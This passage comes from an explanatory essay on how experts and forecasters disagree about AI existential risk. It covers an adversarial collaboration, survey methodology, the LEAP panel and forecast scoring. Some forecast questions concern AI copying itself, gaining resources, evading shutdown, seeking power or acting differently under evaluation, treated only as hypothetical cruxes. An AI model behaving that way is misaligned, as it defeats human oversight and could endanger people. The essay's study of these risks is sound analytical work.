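The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. Six of the concerned lowered their estimates and none raised them, though three of the six attributed this to governments and the public taking AI more seriously. Some sceptics raised their estimates and others lowered them, and their average fell slightly even though their median rose.

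The strict definition of existential catastrophe required extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. Many sceptics thought it would be very hard for an AI to kill everyone, including people in remote places, so a looser definition might have raised their estimates. The organisers therefore also asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance, ten times their figure for existential catastrophe, but the median concerned participant gave it 32%, so the strict definition explains only part of the disagreement.

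### Did the two sides understand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. One was the critics' suggestion that the camps hadn't engaged seriously or had misunderstood each other.

The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the concerned participants spent a median of 31. Afterwards, everyone listed the three best arguments on each side. The sceptics' main points were that many things would have to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard and that the case for danger rests on theory without real examples. The concerned participants included all three when they wrote down the sceptics' case. The sceptics could explain why AI systems might be hard to align with human goals and why competition might make developers careless.

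Concerned participants argued that humanity's survival would require many things to go right, but the sceptics didn't include this when they listed the concerned group's arguments. The sceptics were also much more likely than the concerned participants to name precaution as one of the best reasons for concern. Most people said they were satisfied with the other group, but one sceptic and three concerned participants were dissatisfied, and some complained that the other side had misunderstood them.

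Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against the critics' explanation in their report's summary, but strong evidence in its conclusion. "Moderate" is fairer, because they judged for themselves how well the summaries matched, and they accept that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to reach. A stricter test would be to mix the sceptics' own arguments with the imitations and have other sceptics try to tell them apart.

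The unequal hours make the result more informative about the sceptics, although they are also an obvious criticism of the project. Participants in Field's experiment spent less than five minutes with a warning about technology. These sceptics did the equivalent of two full working weeks, with a reading list and access to specialists, and their median rose by only two hundredths of a point. It is therefore hard to argue that they disagreed with the concerned side only because nobody had told them the arguments. The concerned side had no matching list of sceptical reading, so the project is weaker evidence of how they would have responded to the best case against them.

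The way the organisers chose the sceptics is a bigger problem. They picked people who had put the risk below 1% in a tournament that included months of debate, so argument had already failed to move them. A typical sceptic might be easier to persuade. The organisers could have learned more about this by also inviting people near the middle, at 3% or 5%, who appear only at the edges of the two camps.

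Open Philanthropy paid for the project, helped choose the concerned group and supplied much of the other camp's reading. It was also a major funder of work on AI risk, so the concerned group probably represents one network of researchers better than it represents everyone who is worried about AI. But several members had strong public forecasting records, which makes it harder to dismiss the group as enthusiasts who can't forecast.

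### What 2030 could settle

The camps might instead disagree because they expect different things to happen by 2030. If this were the whole explanation, they would give similar risks once they assumed that a particular event had happened. These are the median answers for some of the cruxes, from participants whose medians on the main question started at 25% and 0.1%:

| Event by 2030 | Chance of event: concerned | Chance of event: sceptics | Risk if it happens: concerned | Risk if it happens: sceptics |
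|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |
| The median superforecaster gives extinction from AI at least 5% | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
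| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 10% | 25% | 0.1% |

(The medians in a row may come from different people, so they don't always fit together neatly.)

The camps have different expectations of AI, especially about dangerous behaviour, but on some questions about ability the sceptics expected more of it. The median sceptic gave AI a 20% chance of solving new mathematical problems by 2030, compared with 10% for the median concerned participant. So the sceptics' low estimates of risk didn't come simply from expecting less of the technology.

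The right-hand columns are the main problem for this explanation. If evaluators found that AI could copy itself and evade shutdown, the sceptics would raise their estimate of the risk tenfold, but only to 1%, while the concerned would be at 25%. The only events in the table that would bring the camps close together are ones that would make the concerned much less worried.

The question about evaluators was nevertheless the best near-term crux. The question was whether METR (then called ARC Evals), which tests whether AI systems could be dangerous, or a similar group would find all three abilities in leading models by the end of 2030. For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant, no other question was expected to remove more disagreement.

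For example, take the pair whose result was the median. Rosenberg and colleagues gave participants invented names, and this sceptic was "Blake", at 0.2%, while the concerned participant was "Yael", at 22.9%. They were 22.7 points apart. If evaluators found the abilities, Blake would go to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, so the gap would widen to about 30 points. If they didn't, Yael would fall to 19.4%, Blake would barely move and the gap would narrow to 19. Blake thought the finding 15% likely and Yael 31.5%, which combine to 22%. On these numbers, Rosenberg and colleagues expect the gap to shrink to 21.48 points, or about 5%. (A plain weighted average of the two gaps gives 21.7 points. Their figure seems to apply the percentage from their logarithmic measure to the gap in points.)

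Whichever figure is used, the best question leaves about 95% of the disagreement between Yael and Blake in place. They are most likely to move closer if 2030 arrives without the finding, which would reassure Yael a little.

The concerned participants disagreed among themselves about what the finding would mean. Some thought it would show that dangerous AI was coming sooner, while others would be reassured that evaluators could catch such abilities in time.

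A question about economic growth divided people in the same way. Participants disagreed both about whether transformative growth would come and about whether it would mean danger, whereas in the ideal example of a crux, two people disagree only about the first. The median chance of the world economy growing by more than 15% in some year before 2070 was 43% among the concerned and 2% among the sceptics, and the highest sceptic's estimate was below the lowest concerned participant's. Ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely and four saw no effect. Some took it as a sign that people had powerful AI under control, and others as a sign that dangerous AI was near. Learning the answer would therefore be expected to widen the gap between the median pair.

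Of the cruxes that would be settled by 2030, the best for each camp was whether people like themselves would change their minds, meaning superforecasters for the sceptics and alignment researchers for the concerned. Their next-best cruxes didn't overlap much either. The sceptics wanted to know whether technologies that could kill everyone were on the way and whether AI would seek power, while the concerned were more interested in progress on alignment.

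Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers said they wouldn't move at all if those researchers halved their estimates. One of them, "Gus", explained, "They seem to think very differently to me". This is close to what Elga expected of large disputes, in which each side stops treating the other as peers. The concerned participants gave superforecasters some weight, but less than they gave their own experts. Rosenberg and colleagues think that if people whose judgement participants trusted changed their minds, participants would mostly take it as a sign that important evidence had appeared, rather than just follow the crowd.

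All these results depend on people knowing how they would react to events they have never seen, and there are signs that they don't know this very well. One question was about two AI incidents, each killing large numbers of people, with the second worse than the first. The concerned camp's median estimate of the risk if this happened was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question, but 17% when they spent an hour on it. The second figure was lower than where they had started, perhaps because they had thought of the public reaction. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. With only eleven people in each camp, the ranking of many cruxes could also be due to chance. The result for the question about evaluators is more reliable than most, but the list is not a precise order of importance.

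Not finding a strong crux doesn't show that none exists. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that 2030 may be too early to reveal much about 2100, and that there may be a better question.

### Near agreement over a thousand years

The camps came closer when they looked further ahead. At a participant's suggestion, the organisers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, which included extinction, the loss of half the population and a fall in average human well-being below 4 on a 10-point scale. The median answers were:

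| When a bad outcome happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

So the concerned median for some bad outcome within a thousand years is 40% and the sceptical median is 30%. (The sceptics' column adds up to more than 100% because each figure is a separate median.)

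This is the project's most surprising result, but it comes from widening the list of outcomes and lengthening the period at the same time. At the end of the project, the concerned group's median on the main question was 167 times the sceptical group's. With the wider list of outcomes, it was less than five times as high for the period before 2100 and 1.3 times as high over a thousand years. Measured as a ratio, most of the agreement therefore comes from counting harms short of extinction. In percentage points, the gap was about 20 on the main question, 27 for any bad outcome before 2100 and 10 over a thousand years, so by that measure the agreement comes from the longer period.

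The two sides may also have different disasters in mind. The median concerned participant gives a 12% chance of AI intentionally causing human extinction before 2100, and the median sceptic gives 0.02%. But the sceptics give a higher chance of a large fall in well-being because people misuse AI, at 4% against 2%. The two camps would still give a government very different advice about what to do this decade. Nobody has a track record of forecasting a thousand years ahead, so it would be unwise to make much of the difference between 30% and 40%.

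Both camps expected AI to outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave this a 90% probability and the concerned gave it 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future. The median answer was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics, and three of the eleven sceptics said never.

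The sceptics gave several reasons why centuries would pass between AI that can do nearly all mental work and AI that runs the world. Some expected a long tail of important tasks that still needed people, as happened with self-driving cars. Others thought that AI would need robots to control physical things, and that robots would improve much more slowly than software. They also thought people might choose not to use the most powerful systems, or find them too expensive. The median sceptic gave a 20.4% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely used, and the concerned gave 4%. The concerned replied that AI could work through computers or get people to act for it, and that human-level AI would quickly speed up its own improvement.

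This part of the disagreement is about facts, some of which can be studied. Researchers can measure how quickly companies adopt AI, how much robots improve and how much AI speeds up AI research. Unlike the date at which AI takes over, these can be tracked year by year. The participants answered when GPT-4 was only weeks old, and both camps may well answer differently now.

### A difference in worldview

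Rosenberg and colleagues thought that part of the disagreement came from differences in worldview. The camps seemed to have different general habits of judgement, which they would bring to subjects other than AI too.

The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and predictions of sudden upheaval usually fail. The concerned group started from what happened to other species when humans arrived, such as the extinction of large mammals on most continents. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that humanity would die out after hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that humanity would go on living safely beside something much more intelligent.

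The camps also differed in how they built chains of premises like Carlsmith's. The sceptics tended to list what would have to go wrong, which "Teshi", a concerned participant, called "default-success". The concerned side tended to list what would have to go right, which Teshi called "default-failure".

They also disagreed about how far to trust theory. If experts agreed on a theoretical solution to alignment, the median concerned participant would lower their risk estimate from 25% to 2%, while the median sceptic wouldn't change theirs. The sceptics wanted evidence of AI systems doing dangerous things. Many of them had followed the argument that AI would seek power whatever its goals, but thought it showed that this was possible rather than likely.

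The worldview explanation fits the discussions well, but it is the least tested of the four. Rosenberg and colleagues arrived at it by reading what people wrote and by finding that the other explanations left much of the disagreement unexplained. "Worldview" could easily become a name for whatever nobody has explained. If the explanation is right, the same people should divide in a similar way over other subjects where theory predicts something unprecedented. The tournament results hint at this, since experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters for every extinction risk, including nuclear war and engineered disease, though the difference was much larger for AI. But that may be because people who already find a danger alarming are more likely to study it.

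It would also help to know where the worldviews come from. Rosenberg and colleagues mention training, personality and social incentives as possible sources. They noticed that the sceptics were more likely to meet deadlines and answered more emails, and some early readers guessed that the concerned group were more open to new experience. Hanson's argument about priors implies that people have some reason to trust their estimate of extinction risk less if it depends partly on personality traits like these.

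### Disputes that an experiment can settle

Adversarial collaborations on other subjects have an advantage that the AI project lacked, because the opponents can test who is right. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, who include researchers from rival teams, used AI to help them work on a dispute among psychologists about how much members of a minority stand out to other people. Once opponents like these agree on a decisive test, they can run it within months.

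Participants in the AI project could complete only the first half of this process. They described each other's views and wrote down what would change their minds, but most of the answers won't be known until 2030. The project's failure to produce agreement is therefore weak evidence against the method. A fairer trial would have both camps design an experiment on a narrower part of the dispute that researchers can test now, such as whether current models behave differently when they detect that they are being evaluated.

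Even then, the opponents might disagree about what the result means. Kahneman himself ran joint experiments with the psychologist Ralph Hertwig on a well-known reasoning error, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. When they published the results in 2001, Kahneman and Hertwig still interpreted them differently.

### An hour with an audience

Some people change their minds about AI risk quickly. About 180 people came to the Harvard event on 11 March 2026, and they were already much more worried than AI researchers. Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes about why advanced AI could cause extinction. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected from colleagues and people in AI safety, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

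*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers of the 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. Their average estimate rose by about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose more, from 50% to 70%, because people chose from broad ranges and the median moved from one range to the next. Most people (54, or 61%) didn't change their answer, while 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it.

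How much people moved depended on how much they already knew:

| Knowledge of the arguments beforehand | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This pattern fits the forecasting projects, in which people who had spent months with the arguments hardly changed their views. Before the event, all the groups gave similar estimates, so having less room to go up doesn't fully explain why the knowledgeable people moved less. Everyone heard the same conversation, but afterwards those who knew less were more worried, so within an hour the event had created a disagreement between newcomers and veterans.

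There were too few experts to rely on their results, since the 20% whose answers went down were two people. Everyone also rated their own knowledge. Soares was both the speaker and one of the paper's two authors. Although the survey was anonymous, some of the audience may have given higher answers because they had just heard a persuasive case and could tell what the survey was about.

A comparison group would have helped, such as one that heard a sceptic speak for 13 minutes and then face the same kind of questioning. If newcomers in that group had moved just as far in the other direction, the event would mainly show that people without settled views tend to follow whoever they heard last. People also became more confident in their estimates, especially those who had known little, perhaps because they had understood something new or only because they had heard a clear speaker. The survey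 ended that evening, so it did not measure whether these changes lasted.

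## How can opinion be compared from one year to the next?

The Harvard audience answered twice in one evening, but to learn whether a whole field is changing its mind about AI risk, researchers have to ask again after a year or more. They can use a repeated cross-section, which puts the same questions to a new sample each time, or a panel, which puts them to the same people.

A repeated cross-section shows what researchers in the field think at each date, including newcomers. But if the average moves, readers can't tell whether researchers changed their minds or different researchers replied. A panel shows who changed their mind and by how much. However, its members drop out, newcomers to the field aren't included, and answering questions about AI every month may lead members to think about it differently from their colleagues.

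Suppose 100 researchers answer a survey. Sixty put the risk of catastrophe at 5% and forty put it at 30%, so the average is 15%. A year later, nobody has changed their mind, but twenty of the forty don't reply. The average falls to 11.25%. The standard deviation, a common measure of how spread out the answers are, falls from 12.2 points to 10.8. The field would seem to have become less worried and closer to agreement, when only the mix of respondents has changed.

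Any change in an average splits into three parts:

M₂ − M₁ = (S₂ − S₁) + (S₁ − M₁) + (M₂ − S₂)

M₁ and M₂ are the averages for everyone who answered in the first and second years. S₁ and S₂ are the averages for only the people who answered in both years. The first bracket is the change in average among the people who stayed, the second is the effect of people leaving, and the third is the effect of people joining. In the example, the three brackets are 0, −3.75 and 0.

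Changes in who answers can also hide a real change of mind. Suppose the twenty concerned researchers who stayed had raised their estimates from 30% to 35%, and twenty newcomers had joined at 5%. The average would be 11%, four points below the first year's, although everyone who changed their mind had become more worried. The three brackets would then be +1.25, −3.75 and −1.5. Calculating them requires knowing who answered both times.

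### Four surveys of AI researchers

The longest series on AI risk is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, a repeated cross-section that the research project AI Impacts has run four times, including the 2023 survey that Dietterich declined to take. AI Impacts writes to everyone it can reach who has published at certain leading AI venues, two at first and six from 2023. According to its *FAQ* on the method, the questions have stayed almost identical, apart from some additions and small updates.

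All four surveys asked about "extremely bad" long-run outcomes, with human extinction as the example. The later ones added questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". These are the median answers from the first three surveys:

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
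| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | not asked | 5% | 5% |
| The same, because humans can't control AI | not asked | 10% | 10% |
| The same from AI advances, within 100 years | not asked | not asked | 5% |

The median estimate for extinction from losing control of AI was twice the median for extinction from AI by any route, even though the first is only one form of the second and so can't be more likely. No respondent contradicted themselves, because AI Impacts randomly gave each person only one version of the extinction question. But the median differed more between wordings than it did over seven years.

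The choice of average matters even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the general extinction question in 2023. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* quotes a mean of 14.4%, which comes from the version of the question limited to 100 years. Three writers could therefore correctly report the same survey's result as 5%, 14% or 16%. Comparing the 2022 median with the 2023 mean would falsely suggest a sharp rise.

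Comparing different surveys is riskier still. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* highlights that 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry in 2024. That 3% is a share of researchers, while the 5% from 2023 is a probability, so the difference between them does not show a fall in concern.

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which sums them up as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The delay matters because the field moves so fast. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) notes that the median respondent expected AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics in about 2054. He reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026.

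### Who didn't answer?

In 2023 AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers and 15% replied. To keep researchers' opinions from affecting who took part, it described the subject in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress" and paid respondents $50. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so at most 5% can have left in annoyance at the questions about extinction. Even if everyone who left had been among the least worried, the median answers to those questions would still have been 5%.

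In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues also looked for groups that were less likely to take part. Women responded at about two-thirds of the usual rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also responded less often, and they gave higher estimates of risk, so their underrepresentation would make the survey's risk figures too low.

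None of this is much evidence about people who never opened the survey. When *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) presented the results, one reader objected that many of those people may have been researchers who aren't concerned about AI. AI Impacts has a good reply to one version of this objection, that AI safety enthusiasts answered the survey in large numbers. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of very advanced AI also had a median of 5%.

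AI Impacts has a weaker reply to the other version of the objection, that sceptics didn't respond because of their views. It asked non-respondents to the 2024 survey for their reasons, but only twelve answered, two of whom mentioned objections to the consequences of such research. AI Impacts concludes that perhaps 10% of non-respondents might have such motives, though it thinks this unlikely, and that the effect on the results would be small anyway.

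The effect could be large. Of every 100 researchers invited in 2023, 15 answered and 85 didn't. Ten per cent of 85 is 8.5 people, more than half as many as answered. If those 8.5 people had all taken part and put the risk below 5%, the new median would have been at about the 22nd percentile of the published answers. The effect is small only if people who decline because of their opinions have much the same opinions as everyone else. But two people out of twelve is too small a sample to support any percentage.

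If sceptics stay away from a survey at the same rate every year, each year's estimate is too high by a similar amount, but the change between years is still about right. The response rate has been falling, however, so the bias may have changed. The rate was about 17% in 2022, after reminders, and 15% in 2023. AI Impacts mentions tens of thousands of non-respondents in 2024, which would put that year's rate below 10%. Comparing people who answered at once with people who needed several reminders would help, because the second group is probably more like the people who never answered.

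### Why the dates moved

Survey respondents also forecast when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming that science continues without major disruption. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) reports that the combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2061 in the first survey and in 2059 in the second. The forecast wait fell by eight years, from 45 to 37, but six of those years were the time between the surveys.

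*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a shift in the forecast date from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey (the 2060 figure comes from later calculations). ChatGPT came out between the two, which is an obvious reason researchers might have changed their minds. But AI Impacts also expanded the survey from two venues to six, so some of the shift could have come from the new respondents. Comparing only respondents from the original two venues would show how much.

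The thirteen-year shift is smaller than the difference made by how the question is framed. AI Impacts asked some people for the year by which such machines would be 50% likely, and their median answer was 20 years away, in 2043. It asked others how likely the machines were within fixed periods. Their median was 30% for 20 years and didn't reach 50% until 40 years, in 2063.

Another group of respondents forecast when machines could carry out every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. Their date was more than 69 years later than the date for tasks, even though a machine that can do every task can do every job. The 2016 survey found a similar gap. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the median respondent forecast a 50% chance of full automation of labour in 100 years, while the combined forecast for tasks was 45 years.

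Forecast dates also depend on how analysts combine the answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, combined the 2023 answers about tasks and occupations and used the median instead of the mean. His 50% date was 2073, 26 years later than the published 2047 for tasks. AI Impacts planned to use his code for later surveys, so anyone comparing the 2024 dates with those from 2023 should check that both were calculated the same way.

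Framing effects, like non-response, distort a trend less if they stay the same from year to year. Researchers can believe that timelines shortened in 2023 without believing the forecast of 2047 itself. AI Impacts found that timelines shortened by one to five decades, depending on the version of the question.

Answers to risk questions are also hard to compare across surveys because the period they cover changes. "Within the next 100 years" covers a later period in each survey, while "before 2100" covers a shorter one, so estimates for 2100 should fall even if nobody changes their mind about the danger. If someone in 2026 gives a 25% risk of catastrophe by 2100, and thinks the danger is the same every year, their estimate should fall to 22% after ten years without a catastrophe.

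### Is 5% a belief or a round number?

The median probability researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. They might hold a stable view, or 5% might be what people write when they think a risk is small but worth mentioning.

People usually answer such questions in round numbers, so the median doesn't move smoothly. Suppose that among 100 respondents, 40 answer below 5%, 20 answer exactly 5% and 40 answer above it. Nine people then move from 1% to 5%, and another nine from 5% to 20%. Now 31 people are below 5%, 20 are at 5% and 49 are above. Almost a fifth of the group has become more worried and the mean has risen by 1.7 percentage points, but the median is still 5%.

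An experiment from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament project gives a stronger reason for doubt. The researchers showed one group examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". That group's answers were nearly a million times lower than answers given as ordinary percentages.

AI Impacts doubts that this undermines its figures. Someone who means one in a million and feels obliged to enter a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also gave 10%, 50% or more, which is hard to explain as a stand-in for a tiny probability. People who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly higher numbers, though one would expect much lower ones if more thought led people to see the risk as tiny.

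These are good reasons to think that 5% doesn't mean one in a million, but they don't show that respondents could tell 5% from 3% or 8%. A similar question in a different survey from the same period had a median of 2%, another round number. So the steady 5% is decent evidence that the middle of the field didn't move to 0.5% or 20%, but poor evidence against smaller shifts.

The series could test this better by also publishing the shares of respondents who gave at least 10% and 1% or less each year. Those shares can change while the median stays the same. In 2023, between a third and a half gave at least 10%, depending on the question.

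### Asking the same people again

LEAP, the panel whose catastrophe forecasts differ so much from the Summit's, can track the same people over time. It has 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. It began in June 2025 and is due to run for three years. The organisers ask new questions in most of its monthly waves, and they did not repeat a question from the first wave until the eighth, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

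The question was how much AI will have affected society by 2040. It uses a ten-level scale, devised by Nate Silver, on which credit cards are a level 7 "technology of the decade", electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Panellists spread their probability across the levels, which gives each person an expected level. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of people who took part in both waves:

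| Average expected level | Wave 1 (2025) | Wave 8 (2026) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters roughly halved, from 0.36 to 0.17 of a level. Both groups went up, but the superforecasters rose more and ended slightly above where the experts had started. The gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81.

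The same people answered both times, so the changes can't have come from a change in who replied. This is an advantage over the AI Impacts series, but we can't tell from it why people's answers changed. Nine months of AI progress is a likely cause, but LEAP publishes its results, so some superforecasters may have changed their answers because they saw what the experts thought.

About two-thirds of the panel (264 of 399 experts and superforecasters) answered both times. The views of the other third could have changed differently. The institute could partly check this by publishing both groups' first-wave answers side by side.

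Of the 264, 74% stayed within one level of their first forecast, 15% rose by more than a level and 11% fell by more than a level. A cross-section would have shown only the small net rise and missed the larger movements in both directions. Some of the 74% also changed their minds, since one level is the difference between credit cards and electricity. The average superforecaster's move of 0.39, for example, falls within one level.

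Some of the individual movement is probably noise, because few people remember what they answered nine months ago. Noise can create false agreement if researchers sort people into camps by their first answers. Suppose everyone's settled view is 10%, but on any given day a random half say 5% and the rest say 15%. A researcher who sorts them by their first answers gets two camps, 10 points apart. When she asks again, both camps average 10%, an effect called regression to the mean. This can't explain LEAP's result, because the institute didn't sort people into experts and superforecasters by their answers to this question.

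Most importantly, the scale measures how much AI will matter, not whether its effects will be good. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases and someone who expects it to kill everyone could both choose level 10. Experts and superforecasters could therefore agree completely on this question and still disagree as much as before about the risk of catastrophe.

### A question about other people's answers

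LEAP's organisers also misreported one result from the first wave, which shows how easily a trend could go wrong. Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. The report originally stated that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance.

The experts hadn't said that, because the question asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the closest match to reality. This was a sensible way to ask, since no scenario will come true in every detail and somebody has to judge which one came closest. But the answers give each scenario's expected share of the votes, which is different from its probability of getting the most votes.

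Suppose Alice is certain that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario, while Bob thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both should answer 23%, even though Alice is sure that most panellists won't choose the rapid scenario and Bob thinks there is a 23% chance that they will.

Readers pointed this out online, and in November 2025 the institute changed the report. In the corrected version, the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say that the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario.

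To combine LEAP's separate risks of catastrophe under slow and rapid progress into a single figure, a forecaster needs the probability of each scenario and can't use the 23% for that. If a later wave asked for real probabilities and the average answer was 35%, some of the rise from 23% might come only from the new wording.

The eighth wave included a better question of this type. The panel's opinion would still settle the answer, but respondents gave the *probability* that more than half of panellists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The median answer was 80% among both experts and superforecasters.

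### What to publish besides the median

In the example with 100 researchers, the median is 5% before the twenty leave and 5% afterwards. It would still be 5% if the forty concerned researchers all went up to 90%, because the median depends only on the people in the middle. Here is the same group if twenty of the concerned leave, and if all forty stay but lower their estimates to 20%:

| | At the start | Twenty leave | Forty move to 20% |
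|---|---|---|---|
| People answering | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean | 15% | 11.25% | 11% |
| Standard deviation | 12.2 points | 10.8 points | 7.3 points |
| Gap between camps | 25 points | 25 points | 15 points |
| Share at 30% or more | 40% | 25% | 0% |

The means in the last two columns are almost the same, but the last column is the only one in which anyone has changed their mind. The gap between the camps distinguishes the two columns most clearly.

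The standard deviation is harder to interpret because it mixes several things. Its square, the variance, splits up like this for two camps:

total variance = average variance within the camps + p × (1 − p) × gap²

Here p is the share of people in the concerned camp, and the average is weighted by camp size. At the start of the example there is no variance within the camps, so the total variance is 0.4 × 0.6 × 25² = 150 and the standard deviation is 12.2. After the twenty leave, p is 0.25, the total variance is 117 and the standard deviation is 10.8. The standard deviation has fallen even though the gap between the camps hasn't changed, so a group that publishes a standard deviation should also publish the size of each camp.

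Variance within each camp is worth reporting separately, because total variance can fall while the main dispute stays as wide as before. For example, two camps can stay 25 points apart while the members of each come to give nearly identical answers. Those members might be learning from each other, or they might be conforming.

A group should also report the tails, for instance how many people give at least 50% and how many give 0.1% or less. If the median is 5% but one expert in ten thinks catastrophe is more likely than not, a regulator might reasonably care more about the second fact. Tails also show when opinion has two peaks. In the 2023 forecasts of full automation by 2080 and by 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of respondents near 0% and another near 100%. When opinion is divided like that, a few people changing their answers can move the median a long way. If 51 people say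 2% and 49 say 90%, the median is 2%, but if two people switch from 2% to 90%, the median becomes 90%.

Disagreement between people is easily confused with each person's own uncertainty. A hundred forecasters who all say "somewhere between 2030 and 2090" agree, though each is uncertain. They would disagree if each confidently named a different year. New evidence could reduce disagreement without reducing uncertainty, or the reverse.

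Percentage points also hide most changes in sceptics' forecasts. Adamczewski compares a pair of forecasts of 1% and 10% with a pair of 0.1% and 10%. The ordinary averages are 5.5% and 5.05%, so a tenfold difference in one forecast hardly changes the average. The geometric mean of the odds gives 3.2% and 1.0% instead. But with this method a single answer of 0% makes the whole group's figure zero, and survey respondents often answer 0%. The simplest solution is to report the gap between the camps' medians both in percentage points and as a ratio.

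Even the gap can narrow without anyone changing their mind if the most extreme members of a camp drop out. Suppose half of the forty concerned researchers had said 20% and half 40%. Their average is still 30%, but if those who said 40% drop out, it falls to 20% and the gap narrows from 25 points to 15, as it would if all forty had been persuaded. The gap is therefore most informative when it is measured among the same people in both years, with their camps fixed in advance. LEAP could publish such a comparison for AI catastrophe if it repeats the questions it asked in 2026.

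## Do forecasts that have come due show who was right?

Surveys can show that forecasters changed their minds, but to find out whether they were right to, someone has to score their forecasts against outcomes. By late 2026 researchers had scored several sets of forecasts about AI, and each camp can find some support in the results. But the scored AI questions are about what AI can do and how fast it spreads, not about catastrophe. The scores help show who is right about existential risk only if people who forecast AI's abilities well also forecast its dangers well.

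### Scoring a probability

The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% probability to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did, in July 2025. Experts gave it 8.6%. Their scores are

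(1 − 0.023)² = 0.95 and (1 − 0.086)² = 0.84

Both scores are bad, since someone who gives every event a 50% chance always scores 0.25. If AI had failed, the superforecasters would have scored 0.0005 and the experts 0.007. One question proves little because events with a 2.3% chance do sometimes happen, so scorers average over many questions.

The Brier score hardly separates small probabilities. The experts gave the medal nearly four times the superforecasters' probability, but their score is only about an eighth better. Forecasts of extinction are much harder to score. A scorer would need several hundred similar questions to tell a forecaster who rightly says 1% from one who wrongly says 0.1%, and if humans did go extinct, nobody would be left to score the forecasts.

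### The first 38 answers

The tournament's organisers wanted to know whether people who forecast the near future well hold any particular view of long-term risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores forecasts on the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025, on subjects including AI, nuclear weapons and renewable energy.

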